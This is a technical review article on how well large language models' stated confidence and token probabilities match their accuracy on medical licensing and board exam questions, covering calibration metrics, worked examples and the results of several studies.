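# Calibration of large language models on medical exam questions and clinical vignettes

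## What calibration means and how it is measured on medical questions

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Such models now pass written medical exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in May and June 2024 on 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 89% correctly. A doctor or patient who reads one of those answers cannot tell whether it is correct unless it comes with a trustworthy measure of confidence.

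Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to answers and the share of them that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level *p* between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

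Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show that 80% was the appropriate confidence.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, depends only on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not on its absolute level. For example, a model might answer 75 of 100 questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 99% on each, and the other 25 incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 89% on each. Its discrimination is perfect, since any cut-off between the two numbers separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Its calibration is poor, because none of the answers at 89% is right. The model is also overconfident, because its average confidence (96.5%) is higher than its accuracy (75%). Overconfidence can occur over a whole test or within one band of confidence, and a model can be overconfident in one band and underconfident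 in another. A model can also be well calibrated with no discrimination. If its stated confidence is 75% on every question and it gets 75% of them right, it is calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers obtain a confidence score in several ways. They can ask the model for a number or phrase that expresses how sure it is (stated confidence, which papers also call verbalized, expressed or elicited confidence). They can read the probability the model assigned to its answer letter (token probability). Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree (sample agreement). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that these scores are not interchangeable, since one model can have well-calibrated token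 probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the opposite. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of score it describes.

The same two researchers checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey. If the pattern holds, evidence of how well these models are calibrated has to come mostly from outside researchers, who often cannot see how a developer trained the model.

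That training matters because developers build a model in stages, and each stage can change its calibration. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and so might continue a question rather than answer it. Instruction tuning then trains the model to answer, using requests paired with suitable replies. Next, in preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and developers tune the model towards the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some groups add medical fine-tuning, which trains a general model further on medical text, questions or dialogues. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, while instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Their position paper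 contains no new experiments and relies on OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 for this point, so the claim is more a hypothesis to test on medical questions than a settled result.

### The question sets

Most of the medical evidence rests on two public collections of exam questions. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MedQA, which draws on real and mock licensing exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most papers use "MedQA" to mean the American part, which has 12,723 USMLE-style questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. These questions average about 117 tokens. A typical one describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, gives his travel and sexual history and his urine results, and asks for the most likely cause. In the paper's sample of 100 American questions, 98 were patient cases of this sort and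 two asked for a single fact. In the mainland Chinese set, 75 of 100 asked for a single fact.

To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each American question, which left four. *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* (2024) notes that versions with five options also circulate. A well-calibrated model with no idea of the answer should report 25% confidence with four options and 20% with five, because those are the success rates of blind guessing.

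MedMCQA is larger and its items are much shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 four-option questions on 21 subjects from mock tests and two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. The average question is about 13 tokens long, which rarely leaves room for a patient history, and many items test recall of a drug, a dose or a definition. The mock tests are used for training, NEET PG for development (4,183 questions) and AIIMS PG for testing (6,150). The subjects are very unevenly represented. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that dental questions make up 19.6% of the test set and social and preventive medicine 4.0%, so a single calibration figure for MedMCQA depends to a fair degree on a model's calibration in dentistry.

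Specialty board questions come from the exams physicians take to qualify in one field, or from the question banks candidates use to prepare. They require narrower and deeper knowledge than a licensing exam, and the sets tend to be far smaller than MedQA.

Vignettes are short written patient cases that ask for a diagnosis or the next step. Nearly all American MedQA questions are vignettes with answer options. Researchers also remove the options, or use published case reports, and have the model name a diagnosis in its own words, which is closer to what a clinician does. Answer options guarantee that the right answer is on the page and give even a guess some chance of success. Without them, a physician or a second model has to decide whether "viral meningitis" should count when the reference answer is "enteroviral meningitis", and there is no single answer letter whose probability researchers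 can read. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's view, the standard metrics break down on open-ended text because both confidence and correctness become hard to define. The problem is less severe for a one-line diagnosis than for an essay, since a grader can usually mark the diagnosis right or wrong, but the grading adds its own error.

### The metrics

All the usual metrics need the same two numbers for each question *i*: the confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *N* the number of questions, the most common metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into *M* bands of confidence, often ten or fifteen bands of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps with weights for band size:

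$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band *m*. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average across the bands, but it doesn't show which is higher. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) translates an ECE of 0.10 into at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten, but a model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE and is underconfident.

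Fixed bands cause trouble when confidence clusters near the top of the scale, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out. One or two bands then hold almost all the answers, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a band. Imagine that the band from 90% to 100% holds 50 answers at 91%, all of them right, and 50 answers at 99%, of which 45 are right. Average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 95%, so the band contributes nothing to ECE, although each half of it is nine points off. Nixon and colleagues proposed the adaptive calibration error, which draws the bands so that each contains the same number of answers. For the confidence in the chosen answer alone, with *R* such bands, it reads

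$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl|\text{acc}(r) - \text{conf}(r)\bigr|$$

The original formula also averages over every possible answer class. Some papers call the same idea equal-mass ECE. Equal-mass bins suit token probabilities, which vary continuously, better than stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence values from chat models without a reasoning mode were multiples of five. When hundreds of answers share the value 95%, there is no natural way to split them into bins.

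The Brier score dispenses with bands. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the lowest score only by giving the true probabilities. It does not measure calibration alone, because it combines a term for miscalibration, a term that rewards separating easier from harder questions, and a term that depends only on accuracy. For a model with accuracy *a*, this last term is $a(1-a)$, which is also the Brier score the model would get by always stating a confidence of *a*. A confidence signal with a higher score does worse than that constant.

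For discrimination, the usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidence values counts, so a model that shaved ten points off every answer would keep its AUROC exactly.

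Many papers also print a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and one point or bar per band. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, points above it show underconfidence, and the vertical distance to the diagonal is the gap used to calculate ECE. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each band holds, so a large dip at 40% confidence may rest on only three questions. Boie and colleagues compare accuracy with the midpoint of each band and call the band overconfident when accuracy is lower. Under that rule, a model that states 99% confidence and is right 96% of the time counts as underconfident in the 90% to 100% band, because the midpoint is 95%.

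### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its stated confidence is 95% and it gets 51 right, an accuracy of 85%. On the other 40 its stated confidence is 80% and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%. It gets 75 right overall.

The gaps are 0.10 in the upper band and 0.20 in the lower, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Both points lie below the diagonal on the reliability diagram. When every band is overconfident, as here, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy (0.89 − 0.75), however one draws the bands.

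For the Brier score, each of the 51 right answers given at 95% confidence adds 0.05², and each of the 9 wrong ones adds 0.95². At 80% confidence, each of the 24 right answers adds 0.2², and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.8². The total is 19.45, or 0.1945 per question. The 25 wrong answers account for 18.36 of that total.

AUROC compares each of the 75 right answers with each of the 25 wrong ones, 1,875 pairs in all. The right answer has the higher confidence in 51 × 16 = 816 pairs, and the two are tied in 51 × 9 + 24 × 16 = 843 pairs. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,237.5 / 1,875 = 0.66.

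Suppose a second model has the same 75% accuracy and outputs 75% confidence on every question. All its answers fall in one confidence band, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer is tied on confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
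|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% or 80% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.1945 | 0.66 |
| Second model | always 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| First model, rescaled | 85% or 60% | 75% | 0 | 0.1725 | 0.66 |

The second model has a better ECE and a slightly better Brier score, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same degenerate case and recommends reading ECE and AUROC together.

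The last row shows that only the first model's confidence helps rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. If someone measures that model's accuracy in each band and replaces 95% with 85% and 80% with 60%, ECE drops to 0, the Brier score falls below that of the constant, and AUROC doesn't change. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores whether the stated percentages are meaningful. That is fair for a patient who reads "95%" on a screen. For a hospital with a few hundred marked questions, the ranking seems more valuable, because the hospital can correct the percentages afterwards but can't add information to a constant by doing so.

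### Two traps in published figures

The first problem with ECE is that small samples inflate it. Chance alone makes the accuracy in each band differ a little from its true value, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, these errors add up across bands instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers in each run and 15 bands of equal width. The measured ECE was systematically well above the true calibration error of zero.

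Medical studies often use samples of this size or smaller. Boie and colleagues drew 100 MedMCQA questions for each of 20 specialties. By a rough calculation, if a perfectly calibrated model answers 85% of 100 questions correctly and all its answers fall into one band, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy. If the answers spread evenly over four bands with accuracies near 85%, the average gap is close to 0.06. An ECE of 0.05 for one model in one specialty is therefore hard to tell from zero.

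ECE can also come out too low when there are too few bands, because errors cancel inside a band. Roelofs and colleagues found that the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the number of answers and bands. The upward bias is worst for well-calibrated models, which makes them harder to identify. Roelofs and colleagues also found that bands with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bands of equal width.

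The second trap is rising accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, set it out with a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy *a* is no higher than *q*, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{BS} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

For a model that always states the same confidence *q* above 0.5, ECE and Brier score both fall as accuracy *a* rises toward *q*. If the model always states 95%, its ECE is 0.35 and its Brier score 0.3625 at 60% accuracy, but 0.05 and 0.0925 at 90% accuracy. Both scores improve even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7% on the American MedQA test set, while GPT-4o scored 89% four years later. With stated confidence fixed at 95%, the ECE would have been 0.58 for the older system and 0.06 for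 the newer one.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, because the models' stated confidence changed too little with difficulty. A model can therefore look well calibrated on an easy exam and badly calibrated on a hard one, even if it states its confidence in the same way on both.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters on five general benchmarks, using pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. A larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger apparent lead in calibration, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and ECE differences over 40 comparisons. They propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting the answers until the two accuracies match. After such corrections, many calibration advantages shrank, and quite often the ranking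 reversed. (They call the method ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation, which is unrelated to the adaptive calibration error of the same abbreviation.) If a study makes no such correction, reporting accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE partly makes up for it. AUROC also helps, because it stays at 0.5 for a model that always states 95% confidence, however many questions the model gets right.

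## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, so researchers, doctors and patients can do it with any commercial chatbot. But the score depends heavily on how they ask.

### Four ways of asking

Most often the model gives its answer and a confidence number in the same reply. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, used this format as their baseline, with the instruction "Provide your answer and your confidence level (0% to 100%)." Other researchers use shorter scales. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, asked for a rating from 0 to 10 on a Polish gastroenterology exam, and *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* used a scale from 1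 to 5 on a Polish vascular surgery exam. On a 0-to-10 scale, a model that would otherwise state 95% has to choose 9 or 10, which shifts its confidence by five percentage points. If the scale starts at 1, researchers also have to decide how to convert ratings to percentages. A rating of 4 out of 5 becomes 80% if they divide by five, but 75% if they count 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%. This decision affects ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC.

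Boie and colleagues used two prompts. In the first, they told the model to answer as an experienced physician, with an explanation and an option letter. In the second, they showed it the question and its full answer and asked only for a score from 0 to 100. A persuasive explanation might therefore raise the score, and a weak one might lower it. The second prompt also asked for "the uncertainty of the proposed answer", although 0 meant definitely uncertain and 100 meant definitely certain. A model that rated its uncertainty instead of following the scale would give the lowest scores to the answers it was most certain of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had an average ECE of about 0.06, which suggests that these two mostly followed the scale.

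Models' stated confidence can also depend on when they are asked for it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which did not use medical exams, measured confidence both before and after a task. Claude Sonnet was underconfident before the task in both experiments that included it. After the task, it was underconfident in one and overconfident in the other.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked models to divide 100% among four answer options. A model could therefore express doubt about its answer only by assigning some of that total to specific alternatives. GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence in its answers, with 74% accuracy. On the 0-to-10 scale that Jaworski and colleagues used, it averaged 94% confidence, with 85% accuracy. GPT-4o thus appears underconfident by 11 percentage points in the first study and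 overconfident by 9 in the second. The studies also differed in their questions and language, so the response format may not explain the whole difference.

Models can also choose among words that correspond to numbers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested this on oral blistering diseases rather than exam questions, with a prompt that assigned a range of confidence to each of three levels. Claude Opus 4.7 chose "low" 18 times, "moderate" 94 times and "high" 88 times. Gemini Pro 3 never chose "low" and chose "high" 128 times. Measured calibration depends partly on the numbers assigned to the words. If answers marked "high" are right 85% of the time, they are five points overconfident when "high" counts as 90% and ten points overconfident when it counts as 95%.

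Even with fixed wording, the stated confidence varies between runs because chat models normally choose their output partly at random. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared the first stated confidence with the average over 20 repeats. Averaging changed ECE from 0.340 to 0.284 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 0.208 to 0.216 for Gemini 3 Pro. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases, so there is little evidence that averaging improves calibration.

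### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Bentegeac and colleagues observe that models usually state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, each model rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 94% to 99% of its answers on a Chinese nurse licensing exam. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated the same confidence, 90, for 99.4% of the X-ray images of children's wrists. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's median confidence was 95% for both right and wrong readings.

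Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people express confidence. People probably write "90% sure" far more often than "87% sure", and a model trained to predict text should reproduce that pattern when it gives a number. This explanation accounts better for the numbers being round than for their being high.

High stated confidence has at least two other possible causes. The best models do well on these exams, so a high average confidence is partly justified. The prompt format may also raise the numbers. When the percentages had to add up to 100, five of the 12 models that Omar and colleagues tested had an average confidence below 70%, which suggests that models state 90% partly because of the usual prompt.

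### Twelve models on licensing questions

Omar and colleagues took 655 multiple-choice questions from official 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery. They had GPT-4 rephrase each question twice, for a total of 1,965 items. Two physicians compared a random 20% of the rephrased questions with the originals and found the clinical meaning unchanged. The rephrased questions help show whether a result holds when the wording changes, but they don't triple the evidence, because a model that lacks a fact will tend to miss all three versions.

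The table lists the published averages. The last two columns follow from them by subtraction, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.5 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | +18.1 | 1.2 |
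| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2 | 77.9 | +18.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | +27.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6 | 84.3 | +33.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | +33.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 80.0 | +31.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | +29.5 | −1.9 |

Omar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.40 between the models' accuracy and their average confidence on right answers, and conclude that less accurate models were more confident. Because the correlation compares models across medical fields rather than individual questions, it can't show whether any given model was more confident on the questions it got wrong.

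The relationship is also less certain than the reported P value of .001 suggests. That value appears to be based on 60 data points, one for each model in each of the five fields, but the five points from a single model are not independent. Across the 12 models in the table, the correlation is −0.43, and with so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. GPT-4 doesn't fit the pattern, with the fourth-highest accuracy and an average confidence of 84%. Neither does Qwen2-72B, with middling accuracy and the second-lowest confidence.

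Seven of the twelve models in the table were overconfident, by 18 to 34 points, and Omar and colleagues' warning about overconfident models applies to those seven. GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and both Claude models were underconfident, and Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. GPT-4o's average confidence was almost 11 points below its accuracy, so anyone who took its percentages at face value would have trusted it too little.

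Omar and colleagues' finding that models were almost as confident when wrong as when right is better supported. The average confidence of all 12 models was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The paper gives the largest difference for any model as 5.4 points, which it attributes to GPT-4o in the abstract and to GPT-4 in the results. The figure belongs to GPT-4o, but the paper's table shows a larger difference of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four models were slightly more confident when wrong.

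Discrimination also depends on the spread of the scores, so a larger difference doesn't guarantee better discrimination. Llama-3-70B's scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points and GPT-4o's about 15. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.57 for Llama-3-70B, 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.60 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence therefore probably separated right from wrong answers slightly better than Llama-3-70B's, though neither did it well.

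### Gastroenterology board questions

In *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues used the 2022 self-assessment test of the American College of Gastroenterology. Of its 300 multiple-choice questions, 297 describe a case. The specialists and trainees who took the test answered 74.5% correctly on average. The prompt asked each model to "rate your confidence in this decision from 1 to 10".

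The study covered 48 models, including commercial ones, open ones and quantized versions (copies stored at lower numerical precision to run on cheaper hardware). According to its abstract, the best-calibrated were o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.2 and an AUROC of about 0.6. Naderi and colleagues compare the Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence. That is an easy standard for a model that is usually right. A model that always stated its own accuracy would score 0.19 at 75% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%, so the best models' Brier scores were about as good as a fixed confidence level could achieve.

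Naderi and colleagues sorted the questions by the share of human test-takers who had answered them correctly, which ranged from 13% to 65% in the hardest quarter and from 89% to 99% in the easiest. The models' confidence stayed high throughout. This alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because questions that are hard for people, such as those about rare facts, may be easy for a model. The low AUROC is stronger evidence, because it shows that confidence barely distinguished the models' correct answers from their wrong ones. The models also could have noticed that they were missing information. Human candidates had an image, such as an endoscopy picture, for 138 of the 300 questions, and the text-only models answered without it.

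In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), some models often gave no numerical confidence rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo omitted it for 284 of the 300 questions, and thirty models omitted it at least occasionally. The study's March 2025 preprint excluded four models that omitted it more than half the time, which leaves 44 with calibration results. If a model tends to omit the rating when it is less sure, its remaining ratings make it look more confident than it is. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the ratings from the models' replies, and a manual check agreed in 153 of 155 cases, so extraction errors are a smaller concern.

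Jaworski and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the 120 questions of the Polish specialty exam in gastroenterology in August 2025. They published every answer with its confidence rating, so readers can count how often the answers at each rating were correct.

| Rating | GPT-4o: answers | GPT-4o: right | GPT-5: answers | GPT-5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 52 (88%) | 63 | 58 (92%) |
| 9 | 53 | 45 (85%) | 44 | 39 (89%) |
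| 8 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| 7 | 0 | – | 2 | 1 (50%) |

If a rating of 9 is counted as 90% confidence, and so on, GPT-4o has an ECE of 0.09, an AUROC of 0.59 and a Brier score of 0.134. Its Brier score would have been 0.128 if it had always stated its actual accuracy of 85%, so its ratings were slightly worse than a constant. GPT-5 has an ECE of 0.07, an AUROC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.112, compared with 0.116 if it had always stated its actual accuracy. This small advantage comes mainly from the 13 answers it rated 7 or 8, of which only seven were right. Answers it rated 10 were little more likely to be right than those it rated 9.

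The correlation between confidence rating and correctness was significant for GPT-5 (0.28) but not for GPT-4o (0.14). Jaworski and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's confidence tracked correctness better, but a difference in significance does not establish that the correlations differ, and their confidence intervals mostly overlap. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning mode on, while GPT-4o had none. Each model answered all 120 questions in a single chat, so its earlier ratings were part of the input for later ones and may have made it more likely to repeat them.

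GPT-4o's AUROC was close to 0.6 in all three studies, even though its average confidence was 63% in one and 94% in another. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the way a model is asked for its confidence affects how high the stated confidence is much more than how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Other models have scored higher, including GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 0.67 on MedQA with the plain prompt that Qin and colleagues used.

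### Prompts about atypical presentations

Qin and colleagues made an early attempt to improve the confidence numbers that models give, using a medical prompt about atypical presentations. In these cases, the patient lacks the usual features of a disease or has unusual ones, as older patients often do. Doctors miss such cases more often, so a model that noticed them might have good reason to be less confident.

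They tried two prompts. One asked the model to rate how typical the whole scenario was, from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical). The other asked for such a rating for each symptom and sign. In both cases the model also gave an answer and a confidence *c*. With *K* ratings $A_1, \dots, A_K$, where *K* is 1 for the whole-scenario prompt, the adjusted confidence is

$$c' = c \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{A_k - 1}$$

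If every rating is 1, the confidence does not change. A stated confidence of 95% on a scenario rated 0.5 becomes 0.95 × 0.61, or about 58%. The formula cannot raise confidence because the multiplier is at most 1.

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro on the development sets of MedQA and MedMCQA and on PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. They report that their method cut calibration error by about 60%. The table gives results on the 1,272 MedQA questions for the whole-scenario prompt, which worked best. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy with this prompt.

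| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, scenario prompt | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, scenario prompt | Brier score, scenario prompt | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.351 | 0.084 | 0.553 | 0.530 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.331 | 0.124 | 0.613 | 0.547 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.369 | 0.105 | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.181 | 0.192 |

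The drop in ECE is large, but a formula that can only reduce confidence will nearly always help a model that is far too confident, even if the ratings are uninformative. If the ratings helped identify the model's errors, AUROC should rise as well, but with the whole-scenario prompt it fell in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For three of the four models on MedQA, the adjusted confidence was still worse than giving every answer the same confidence. Qin and colleagues also found no clear relationship between GPT-3.5 Turbo's typicality ratings and its calibration error, and no consistent relationship between the ratings and its accuracy. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the discount than from any recognition of atypical cases.

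The symptom-by-symptom prompt had more mixed results. AUROC rose in eight of 12 combinations, but ECE improved less. Some of the largest increases were on PubMedQA, where Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was between 10% and 25% on questions with three possible answers. That is well below the 33% expected from random guessing and suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring, so the PubMedQA figures deserve little weight.

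Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step before answering improved its results more than either medical prompt did. On MedQA, its accuracy rose from 75.6% with the plain prompt to 83.2%, its AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.710, and its ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.065. If the model was overconfident in every band, its average confidence barely changed, from about 89% to 90%, so most of the fall in ECE came from the higher accuracy.

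Neither Boie and colleagues nor Jaworski and colleagues used typicality ratings when they tested newer models. Other work, including *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) and *Just how sure are you?* (2026), has turned to questions about medical images. Researchers have also moved from prompts to training, and *Just how sure are you?* cites several methods that train a model to state better-calibrated confidence, some with reinforcement learning.

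### Which models researchers have measured

Publication dates don't reliably show how current these results are. Omar and colleagues published in May 2025, but the newest models in their table date from mid-2024.

| Study | Questions | Newest models | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet | 0–100% with the answer |
| Omar and colleagues | 655 licensing questions in three versions | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | percentage for each option |
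| Naderi and colleagues | 300 gastroenterology questions | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–10 rating |
| Jaworski and colleagues | 120 gastroenterology questions | GPT-5 | 0–10 with the answer |
| Boie and colleagues | 2,000 MedMCQA questions | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 | 0–100 in a second prompt |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, appear to be the newest models with published measurements of stated confidence on text-only medical exam questions. Boie and colleagues caution that even these models may each use the 0–100 scale differently, so a difference in ECE between them can reflect how they express confidence as much as how accurately they estimate their chance of being right.

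The study of oral blistering diseases included a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, compared with 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3, yet their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost equal (0.104 and 0.109). A large ECE with a low Brier score suggests underconfidence. For example, a model that always stated 70% confidence and was right 95% of the time would have an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.11.

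Outside the medical literature, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% accuracy. Stating 76% confidence on every question would score 0.182, so the model's confidence was much more informative than GPT-4o's stated confidence on either gastroenterology exam. It remains unclear whether this holds on medical questions.

In the most recent large comparison on MedQA, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 15 configurations of text-generating models, including GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026. They asked the models only for the answer letter, so the study did not measure stated confidence. The best configuration answered 96.9% of the 1,273 questions correctly. Its roughly 40 wrong answers are too few to measure precisely how a model's confidence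 changes when it is wrong, so a study of the newest models will probably need harder questions.

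## Probability of the answer token

Even when a model outputs only a letter, researchers can often read the probability it assigned to that letter. This score needs no extra prompt and is much more finely graded than a stated percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

### From scores to a probability

At each step a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the formula without a temperature, which is the same as setting *T* to 1 here:

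$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y;x)/T}}{\sum_{z \in V} e^{L(z;x)/T}}$$

In this formula, *x* is all the text so far, including the question, the options, the instructions and anything the model has already written. *V* is the vocabulary, $L(y;x)$ is the score of token *y*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a letter that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

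The second column below shows the scores a model might give the five options of a question. The example leaves out all other tokens for now.

| Option | Score | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.8% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| B | 5.0 | 76.8% | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| C | 3.5 | 17.1% | 4.7% | 24.4% |
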